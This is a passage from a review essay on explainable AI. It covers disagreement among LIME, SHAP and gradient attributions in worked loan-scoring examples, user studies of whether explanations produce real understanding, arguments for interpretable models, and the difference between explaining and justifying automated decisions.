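The rank correlation is −1, the worst possible. Signed rank agreement is zero, because the balance is the only feature with the same rank in both lists and its signs are opposite. All six methods are still exactly right. The gradient for the balance is negative because a higher balance lowers the risk score, and the other figure for it is positive because being overdrawn raised this applicant's score compared with an empty account. When two explanations of a loan denial gave bankruptcy opposite signs, one of Krishna's interviewees called it "a clear disagreement", but those explanations may both have been right for the same kind of reason.

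The gradients' ranking also depends on the units. If the bank recorded debt in hundreds of thousands of dollars, debt would have a weight of 1 and move from last place to first.

This account fits the earlier results well. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad and that gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. When Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input gave similar explanations. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad formed a separate group.

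Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If no linear model matches the black box everywhere, any explanation that fits one neighbourhood well will fit some other neighbourhood badly. Its error there will be at least as large as the worst error of the best overall linear model, which is 0.15 in the three-feature loan network. The explanation fitted to the four nearest cases has no error on those cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.15 somewhere else. For an applicant with no problems, it is wrong by 0.6.

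Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the black box whenever the black box is simple enough. For continuous features such as debt, this favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad over LIME and SHAP. But it also favours one question over another. An applicant who asks how much the overdraft hurt them wants 0.12, not −0.02. For a linear model, anyone who knows the applicant's values can convert one figure into the other. Tests of faithfulness have the same bias. In Han and colleagues' experiments, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added random amounts to them.

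### Harmless and damaging conflicts

Two explanations can disagree harmlessly if they answer different questions and both answers are true. But if they give incompatible answers to the same question, the conflict is damaging because at least one of them must be wrong.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of conflict. The first is how a method treats features that act together. In the three-feature loan network, high debt adds nothing for an applicant with no other problems, 0.6 for the applicant with all three, and 0.3 when SHAP averages over all the orders in which features can be added. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. *GRANITE*'s remedy is to divide the inputs into regions where these interactions matter less. Among applicants with a short job history, all three figures become 0.6, and among the rest they all become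 zero.

The second source of disagreement is how a method fills in missing features when features are correlated. One version of SHAP draws the missing values from all customers, and another draws them only from customers who share the applicant's known values. The two versions disagree about the network that rejects everyone with a low income and ignores debt, when 900 of the 1,000 customers have either a low income and a large debt or a high income and an ordinary debt. For a rejected applicant with a large debt, the first version assigns 0.5 to income and zero to debt. The second assigns 0.3 to income and 0.2 to debt, because learning that someone has a large debt raises the probability of rejection from 50 to 90 per cent.

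Both versions are correct about what they measure. The first measures how the network uses debt, and the second measures how much knowing the debt helps us predict the decision. The conflict becomes damaging when the bank cites the 0.2 in a letter as a reason for the rejection.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which mathematical properties the user prefers. That is reasonable for the attributions themselves, but people use them to make predictions, which can be wrong. To find out whether a conflict is damaging, a user can use each explanation to predict the network's score for the same altered application. In the linear example, the gradient and LIME's weight both imply that adding $6,000 to the account lowers the score by 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. In the three-feature network, LIME weights of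 0.3 and 0.6 for debt imply different scores for an applicant who clears it, and rescoring the application shows that the weight of 0.6 gives the right prediction.

If there are too many features to test this way, the user can rerun both methods with the same replacement values, the same neighbourhood and several random seeds. If the conflict disappears, the settings or chance caused it. Otherwise, the user needs to run a test on the network. An applicant who receives only a letter cannot do any of this, so the bank has to explain what comparison each figure is based on.

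### Several idealized models at once

In the abstract of *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, a 2023 talk for the Central New York Humanities Corridor, Fleisher argues that treating explanation methods as sources of idealized models can "partially alleviate" the disagreement problem. Fleisher's 2026 CV lists talks on the subject up to June 2025 but no published paper, so the details are not yet available. Still, the idea is easy to apply to harmless conflicts. Two models can appear to conflict and still both give understanding if each leaves out different things to show a different pattern.

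Treating explanation models as idealizations only partially resolves their disagreements. It does not help if two models make incompatible predictions about the pattern that both are supposed to display. A defender could also excuse any conflict afterwards by saying that the methods idealized differently. To avoid this, the user has to state beforehand which question each model is used to answer.

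Sullivan suggests that if LIME or SHAP fails as a minimalist idealization, it might still succeed as part of what Weisberg calls multiple-model idealization, in which scientists use several models because no single one has all the virtues they want. Chemists, for example, use both valence bond models, which assign electrons to bonds between particular atoms, and molecular orbital models, which spread electrons over the whole molecule. The two kinds of model make incompatible assumptions, but each is useful for some purposes.

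But some conflicts between these models do matter to chemists. The simplest valence bond picture of oxygen pairs up all the electrons, which implies that a magnet will not attract it. In fact, liquid oxygen sticks to a magnet. The molecular orbital model accounts for this because it leaves two electrons unpaired, so chemists use that model for this question.

Sullivan would combine LIME and SHAP with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Each method could then meet less demanding rules. This might also make deception harder, because researchers who rigged a model to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But Sullivan warns that somebody has to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and that people who receive several may become confused. Sullivan therefore suspects the approach suits engineers who audit models better than it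 suits the public.

Each explanation model is best used for one assigned question, not averaged with the others. In the three-feature network, averaging SHAP's 0.3 and the narrow LIME fit's 0.6 gives 0.45, which is neither debt's average effect nor its effect for this applicant. Matching models to questions also reduces the second difficulty, because an auditor can keep all the models while the applicant receives only the one relevant to their question.

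### Whether agreement is evidence

Annika Schuster and Florian Boge, in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make agreement between explanation methods a condition of trust. They start from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if several methods with different flaws give the same result, the flaws probably did not produce it. They propose two criteria.

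- **Explanation method robustness.** A single method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones.
- **Explanatory robustness.** Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same case, and should not agree indiscriminately across different cases.

The main part of the second criterion is d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε, where X(z) and X̂(z) are two methods' explanations of the same input and output, φ translates X̂(z) into the format of X(z), d measures the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. A method's agreement with other methods counts only if the method has passed the first criterion.

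The first criterion can penalize a correct explanation. Suppose the three-feature network counts a job history as short if it is under two years. Two applicants each have ordinary debts and one late payment, and have been in their jobs for 23 and 25 months. Both score 0.3. But a large debt would add 0.6 to the first applicant's score and nothing to the second's, so a method that explains the role of debt correctly has to give different explanations for two very similar cases.

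The second criterion has a deeper problem. Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same goal, and they treat LIME and SHAP as comparable because both can explain a single decision. Han and colleagues' account shows that this requirement is too loose, because two methods that explain the same decision can still answer different questions. But if we also require the methods to use the same neighbourhood, replacement values and loss, they become almost the same calculation, and their agreement means little. Agreement is informative only when the methods answer the same question but are likely to make different errors.

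Agreement between two explanation methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method has a 70 per cent chance of being right about whether more debt would raise or lower a score. If their errors are independent and they agree, they are right 84 per cent of the time (0.49 / 0.58). If the second method copies the first in half of all cases, the figure falls to 75 per cent. If it always copies the first, the figure stays at 70 per cent because agreement adds no information.

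LIME and SHAP both describe the network as a sum of separate contributions. In the three-feature example, SHAP and the equally weighted LIME fit agree on all three weights, but both give debt only half the effect that clearing it would have. The narrow LIME fit gets this effect right, yet a majority vote among the three explanations would reject it.

Both methods also rely on altered copies that may look nothing like real customers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites research showing that people can exploit this to make a biased model look harmless under both methods. Sullivan reports that attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME, so in those cases the two methods could agree because the same attack had worked on both.

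Agreement still has some value in practice. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reports that agreement between explanations correlated strongly with how well they matched the data. This is encouraging for researchers who study the data, but a faithful explanation of a bad model may not match the data at all. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, LIME and SHAP had similar trouble capturing the direction in which outputs changed when features changed. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting their criteria correlates with correctness.

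Whether agreement between LIME and SHAP is good evidence that they are right also depends on the network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common local explanations are uninformative unless we can assume the model is fairly simple or robust. If a network is close to linear near the applicant, LIME and SHAP will tend to agree because both fit it well. Otherwise, they may agree because both miss the same interaction.

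Developers can also train a network so that different methods explain it in the same way, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. This may make the network simpler, in which case the shared explanation could well be right, but it may only change the network so that both methods produce the same misleading explanation. Rescoring altered applications can tell these cases apart, because it does not rely on either method.

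## What people learn from explanations

People can learn nothing from an explanation even when it describes a network correctly. If understanding is an ability, as Páez holds, researchers can measure it by giving people tasks. They can also ask people how well they think they understand a model, but these ratings often differ from the task results.

### Tasks and ratings

In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input. Counterfactual simulation comes closest to testing understanding-why, since a rejected applicant wants to know what would have happened with a smaller debt. Researchers can also give people a faulty model and see whether they notice the fault. The easiest measure is to ask people to rate their own understanding,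 for example from 1 to 7.

People can do well on a badly designed prediction task without understanding the model. LIME reports usually include the model's predicted score, so anyone asked to predict the output for the same input can copy it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) lists three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction. People can also predict an accurate model's output by working out the right answer themselves, without knowing anything about the model.

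Tests that ask people to judge models have a similar problem. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a test in which people see five photos that three image classifiers label identically. They have to pick the most accurate classifier using only explanations from LIME, SHAP or another method. But the researchers chose photos for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, so a participant could succeed by picking the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible.

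Some researchers use language models instead of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can ignore the explanations. When they do, their correct predictions are not evidence that the explanations would help a person.

### LIME's own experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions on other photos to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the ten predictions.

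| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. Twelve students had already suspected the snow, probably because of the two mistakes. The flaw was also easy to recognize once LIME highlighted the snow, since anyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf.

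The newsgroup experiments are more convincing because the flaw was already in the data, a popular collection of messages from online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was only 57.3 per cent accurate on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects. A second classifier, trained with many such words removed, was less accurate on the newsgroup messages (88.6 per cent) but more accurate on the web pages (69 per cent).

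The researchers then recruited people online who had no expertise in machine learning, showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side, and asked which would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, although the worse classifier scores higher on the usual accuracy test. A simpler explanation method also worked well, but LIME worked better.

In another experiment, participants read LIME's explanations of the worse classifier and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other participants, for three rounds in all. Each round took a participant less than four minutes on average, and the classifier's accuracy on the web pages rose. Deleting words that the classifier ignored would hardly have changed it, so the improvement suggests that LIME had identified words the classifier used. The participants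 learned something true about the classifier and used it, without knowing how the classifier combined the words.

### Flaws that testers do not expect

The newsgroup participants could see the suspicious words. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when testers do not know what to look for. They trained image networks to rely on a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to estimate a child's age from it.

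A tester who looks only at X-rays without the tag will not discover that a network relies on it, because no explanation can highlight something that isn't in the image. This also applies to LIME, which the study did not include. Even testers who knew about the blur found it hard to detect. LIME might highlight a blurred background, but its user could not tell whether the blur or the scenery mattered to the network. The attribution methods in the study also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even for networks that did not rely on it.

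The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. One group saw SmoothGrad's attributions. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the output, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. These are the median answers:

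| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues are slightly too harsh in concluding that none of the methods is effective without a warning. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated them the same. But the lower rating was a 3, which is neutral, and a tester who feels neutral might let the faulty model through. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject it. TCAV can test a concept only after somebody has thought of it, so it offers little protection against unexpected faults.

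*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The two results are compatible because EDS assesses the explanations rather than the people who read them, and an explanation can contain a clue that most testers overlook.

### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to rule out copying and guessing. They used one neural network that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000, and another that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's decisions and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The test cases were split evenly between those the network got right and those it got wrong,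 so knowing the true answer did not help. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the output for altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of the network's decisions on the original inputs.

The 32 students gave 2,166 responses. Before they saw explanations, they were right 71 per cent of the time about the census network and 63 per cent about the review network. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for the census data, with a margin of error of about 9 points, but by only 1 point for the reviews. None of the other four methods produced a clear gain on either dataset, although one that compared each input with a similar known case helped in the counterfactual tests.

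This is the best evidence that LIME helps people predict a model's behaviour, but it is not strong. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons, each testing one method on one dataset, and only LIME's result for the census data was statistically significant (p = 0.014). If no method worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13 per cent of the time. With the two datasets combined, LIME's gains in the forward and counterfactual tests were each between 5 and 6 points, and neither was significant.

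One of the reviews shows how LIME can fail. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated the review as negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given each of its five words a weight of less than 0.04 and set the starting score at 0.91. A student who trusted those weights would have expected the review to stay positive however the words were changed.

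Inherently interpretable models do not solve this problem by themselves. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people used a linear model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. The model had two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or did not. All versions gave essentially the same price for any apartment, so only the presentation differed.

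People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, while people who saw all eight weights did worse than those who saw none. Seeing the two-feature model's weights did not make people follow the model more closely, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct a pricing mistake than people who could not. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The weights were the model's own, so an unfaithful explanation cannot be to blame. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. Replacing black boxes with readable models, as Rudin proposes, guarantees that the weights are correct, but people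 can still miss what follows from them.

The effect of incorrect explanations is harder to study, because researchers seldom know exactly how faithful an explanation is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the classifier. They showed 200 people wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on whether it contained a peak or a valley, hidden among similar random bumps. A heatmap highlighted this feature, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it partly missed. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

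| Overlap of heatmap with the relevant part | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70 per cent overlap, people learned almost nothing. The difference between 85 and 100 per cent could be due to chance. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. It also provides little evidence about Fleisher's defence of idealizations, because moving a heatmap at random adds error without simplifying anything or bringing out a pattern.

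Even a perfect heatmap showed participants where to look but not whether a peak or a valley meant class A, much as a list of important features can leave out how the model uses them. Only 23 of the 51 people who saw a perfect heatmap got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern, and nine named a wrong one. Those nine may have been unable to put what they had learned into words, or they may have found a way to predict the classifier without understanding it.

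*Transferable XAI* (2026) reports a clearer benefit, this time from carrying explanations over from one prediction task to a related one. People who received explanations estimated the explainer's output more accurately than people who did not. This shows that people can learn how an explainer behaves, which helps them with the black box only where the two agree.

### Felt and tested understanding

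To test Babic and colleagues' charge of ersatz understanding, researchers have to measure both whether people feel they understand a model and whether they actually do, but many measure only the feeling. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists how studies measured understanding. For most items, people say whether they agree with statements such as "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment". Only a few items test people's understanding, for instance with a question about which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis.

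Hase and Bansal found that relying on ratings is risky. They asked students to rate whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for both datasets, 5.4 out of 7 for the census data and 4.8 for the reviews, although it hardly helped with the reviews. A student's rating of an explanation also didn't predict whether that student would then answer correctly.

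Data scientists can also be overconfident about what they learn from explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model of people's incomes. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalized additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built in six common problems, such as duplicate categories. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six on average, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

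For one of the problems, the researchers had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Only four participants were suspicious. Another remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The explanation described the model accurately, and this participant read it correctly but mistook the model's pattern for a fact about incomes. Kaur and colleagues write that some participants used the tools to "rationalize suspicious observations".

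In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the scores in the charts for individual predictions meant. The researchers gave some participants charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. However, people who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49.

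The experiment with the curves gives the clearest comparison between people's sense of understanding and their ability to predict. When the heatmaps were perfect, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 per cent overlap, 40 per cent agreed, and at 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent did. Yet nobody in either of these two groups got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right, and the averages were close to guessing. Self-ratings correlated with better predictions only when the heatmaps were perfect, and then only modestly. In practice, people seldom know how faithful an explanation is, so they cannot tell whether to trust their sense of understanding.

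These results support one of Babic and colleagues' claims, that explanations often leave people feeling they understand more than they do. But the results do not show that the understanding is always false. The newsgroup participants improved a classifier they had never seen, and LIME probably helped students predict the census network. The illusion is not limited to post-hoc methods, since some of the overconfident data scientists were using an inherently interpretable model.

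Recent reviews also find mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes several studies in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance on a task. In one of them, explanations helped no more than showing the model's confidence scores. The review also cites a survey that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. But people can understand a model better without performing better on the task. For example, a doctor who learns exactly why a network flagged a scan might still make the same diagnosis.

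Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend contrastive explanations, but the case for them still needs better evidence. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that people reported understanding explanations of this kind less well than lists of important features. This finding concerns how clear the explanations seemed, rather than whether they helped people predict the model's decisions. Hase and Bansal did test prediction, using a method that showed step by step which changes would reverse a decision, and found no definite gain.

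People could even give higher ratings to the wrong kind of explanation. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews. They then had a language model write explanations that used the same cues, and asked 166 others to compare these with highlighted words. Participants rated the written explanations higher on understandability, trust and persuasiveness. But an explanation built from people's existing beliefs will seem clear to them whether or not the classifier uses those cues. The shoppers in the stocking experiment would probably have found "the knit" a very understandable reason. Testing whether the written explanations also help people understand the classifier would require participants to predict what it does when a review changes.

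### Whether a warning helps

Unlike physicists who use the gas law, readers of explanations often seem not to notice what has been left out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on both what an explanation stated and what it left unspecified. With the kinds of explanation they found easiest, people understood the stated content well but the gaps poorly. A short LIME report could easily have the same effect. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes adding a second explanation, chosen to prevent misreadings of the first.

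A bank might instead tell applicants that the explanation is a simplification. None of these experiments compared the same explanation with and without such a statement, but three tried something similar. Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists a tutorial on the tools, and most still could not say what the scores meant. The warning about spurious cues lowered the median rating of the faulty dog classifier among people who used TCAV, but not among those who used SmoothGrad. In the apartment experiments, a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout worked much better. People who saw the model's weights were then about as good at correcting its mistake as those who did not see them.

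This suggests that a warning helps when it identifies the case where the explanation fails, and that a general disclaimer may do little. Researchers could test this with the three-feature loan network. Participants would see the weights from the narrow LIME fit and predict the applicant's score, first after the debt is cleared and then after the job history is also longer. Anyone who subtracts the weights will get the first answer right and the second wrong. Some participants would also read a sentence saying that the weights apply only to single changes. If this warning works, they should still get the first answer right but stop subtracting the second weight.

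## How much understanding a decision requires

How good an explanation has to be depends on what somebody wants to do with it. A warning that LIME's weights hold only for single changes is enough for an applicant who plans to pay off one debt, but it is of little use to an applicant who suspects that the bank marked them down for their age.

### Four purposes

Finding faults requires the least understanding. The explanation only has to point to a suspicious feature, which a developer can then test by changing it and watching the output. The weight it gives that feature can be badly off, and a false alarm only wastes time. Rudin describes a network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which refers to the machine, not the patient. Rudin concedes that even an explanation model would have exposed this. But an explanation with nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove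 that the network is sound, because the explanation may have missed the faulty feature.

An applicant who wants a different result next time needs a fuller explanation. It has to identify something they can change, give the correct size and direction of its effect for them, and show whether the change is enough to secure the loan. LIME's equally weighted fit in the three-feature example gets the size wrong. Babic and Cohen also point out that the boundary between acceptance and rejection moves when developers update a model with new data, so even a perfect explanation of last year's decision can be a poor guide to this year's.

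Someone who contests a decision needs to know about features they cannot change, such as age, and about mistakes in their file. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, separates objections to the data from objections to the reasoning. A person can spot wrong or missing data by reading the file, but must know how the decision was made to dispute its reasoning. COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, requires more than 130 entries. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A printout of the form would include the wrong entry, which a list of the three most important features might omit.

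A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network mainly wants to know whether it is correct. An explanation helps if it makes correct diagnoses easier to tell from incorrect ones. It also has to show accurately which facts the network has already taken into account. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient smokes must know whether the network used that fact, or the doctor may count it twice or not at all. An explanation that leaves out smoking for brevity could therefore do harm, even if it would be good enough for a developer.

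### Replacing the black box

An inherently interpretable model lets the bank show the applicant the actual calculation, so the applicant can more easily contest the decision or work out what to change. Rudin argues that such models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data are tables of meaningful features.

Part of the evidence comes from a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes had no advantage over interpretable models on these data, and the two-layer additive model described earlier won a prize. Interpretable models had a further benefit in the project on New York's electrical grid, where the team could read its models and so found errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved its predictions more than any change of algorithm had, and comparing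 algorithms on a fixed dataset would not measure that gain.

Rudin also has a theoretical argument. A limited amount of data usually leaves many different models almost equally accurate, and the larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. To find a simple model, an algorithm can minimize

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of conditions in the model)

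With λ = 0.01, an extra condition is worth including only if it raises accuracy on the training cases by at least one percentage point. An algorithm of this kind took under a minute to find the three rules that predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. The argument gives developers a good reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee they will find one.

Later work mostly supports the claim. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. But a simple model can still be worse at a particular task. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, cite one of those studies in arguing that some complex models may have no equally accurate simple counterpart. They expect this problem to be greatest for text, images and very large general-purpose models.

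For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a photo with parts of training photos. To identify a sparrow, such a network compares the bird's head and throat with typical ones and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But hidden layers calculate the similarities, so a viewer learns which parts the network treated as alike but not why.

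Even a simple formula stops being useful if it has too many inputs. Babic and Cohen note that a rule with 10,000 inputs would not help an applicant plan. In their fictional law school, a linear model is also less accurate than a neural network, misclassifying nine of 150 students instead of six. Whether giving every applicant a usable formula justifies three more mistakes is a moral question. Babic and Cohen tentatively favour banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake, but would not require interpretable models everywhere. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

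The case for interpretable models can hold even if LIME is useful. Fleisher could be right that the bank's letter gives the applicant some understanding, but the bank could still have no good reason to use a network, because an interpretable model would probably predict defaults as well and explain each rejection better.

### Explaining and justifying

A fully transparent decision can still be wrong. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu imagine a simple program that ranks kidney patients by proper medical criteria but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Nobody would trust this program, because anyone can understand how it decides.

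Motivating reasons move somebody to act, while normative reasons count in favour of the action. An explanation should give the first kind and a justification the second. Babic and Cohen called explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" in 2023, complaining that they do not supply motivating reasons. In their example, one pilot flies behind another. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says that the gap between the planes had grown too large. Either would be a good reason to slow down, but the follower will not expect the leader to slow down the next time they meet cloud, and the planes may collide. Babic and Cohen excuse human judges who cannot identify their own motives, but not software, because developers can choose models whose workings they can report.

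By 2026, Babic and Cohen, writing with Savulescu, had concluded that the right that matters to people affected by automated decisions is a right to a justification, not to an explanation. They imagine a queue of 100 kidney patients. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom is 57th. The three find it hard to see how anyone could justify his position, and they think we can judge this from the outcome and the moral principles at stake, without opening the black box.

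But the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was justified, because a program that put the sickest patients first would produce the same queue as one that put white patients first. We would judge the two programs very differently. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out which feature made the difference, for instance by changing Tom's recorded race and running the program again. The rule about red sports cars would be even harder to spot from outcomes. Justifying a decision therefore often depends on explaining it. A justification also can't replace an explanation when people want to know what to change. If a bank cites a respectable reason that played no part in the rejection, the applicant is in the same position as the second pilot.

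The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. In Buijsman's summary, people need explanations to work out how to reach their goals under a system's rules and to hold others to account for mistakes and unfairness. An explanation that serves both aims has to meet the standards for changing a result and for contesting one. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Their objection is weaker for the loan, where the applicant has an obvious use for the explanation and the bank could provide a good one.

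There is also a dispute about whether a network has reasons at all. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli points out that we usually explain human decisions in terms of beliefs and aims. He argues that such an explanation, if it tracks the system's behaviour, is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* adds that people need such explanations to be responsible for decisions they base on a system's recommendations.

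Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that these methods fit neither of the two main views of reasons. On one view, a person's reasons are states or dispositions that lead them to act, and it is unclear how anything inside a network could amount to regarding debt as a point against someone. On the other view, giving someone's reasons means showing their decision in a good light from their own perspective. This requires assuming that the decision-maker has recognizable beliefs and concerns, and being able to answer further questions, such as why debt matters to them. A LIME report cannot support such answers. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, disagree. They defend explaining an AI system's outputs by its reasons, starting from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us.

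Graff's argument does little to weaken the case for LIME, because Graff thinks causal explanations suit these methods better, and Fleisher's account of understanding requires only information about causal patterns. The bank should not tell applicants that the network "thought" their debts were too high, since this suggests a judgment that nobody made. The bank can still have reasons of its own. According to *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, what matters in law is an institution's justifying reasons rather than the personal motives of its staff.

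### Post-hoc explanations in medicine

Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can help doctors without reproducing a network's reasoning. They claim that these explanations provide functional understanding, make decisions more accurate and help doctors justify those decisions to others. The argument assumes that explanations which only approximate a network do bring these benefits.

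The best evidence they cite is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI system's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

This supports the claim about accuracy, but it does not show that the radiologists understood the network better. A map that directs a radiologist's attention to the right part of the lung would help even if it had come from a different program. Researchers could check by swapping in maps from a second, equally good network. If the radiologists did just as well, the benefit would come from knowing where to look, which would be acceptable for diagnosis but would not be evidence that they understood the network better.

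Hatherley and colleagues base that claim on a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to a changed input. Buijsman cites the same experiment as one of several in which explanations did little or nothing to improve people's performance or how well they relied on a system. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people may predict a model better without making better decisions. But in other experiments Buijsman cites, explanations did not improve prediction either.

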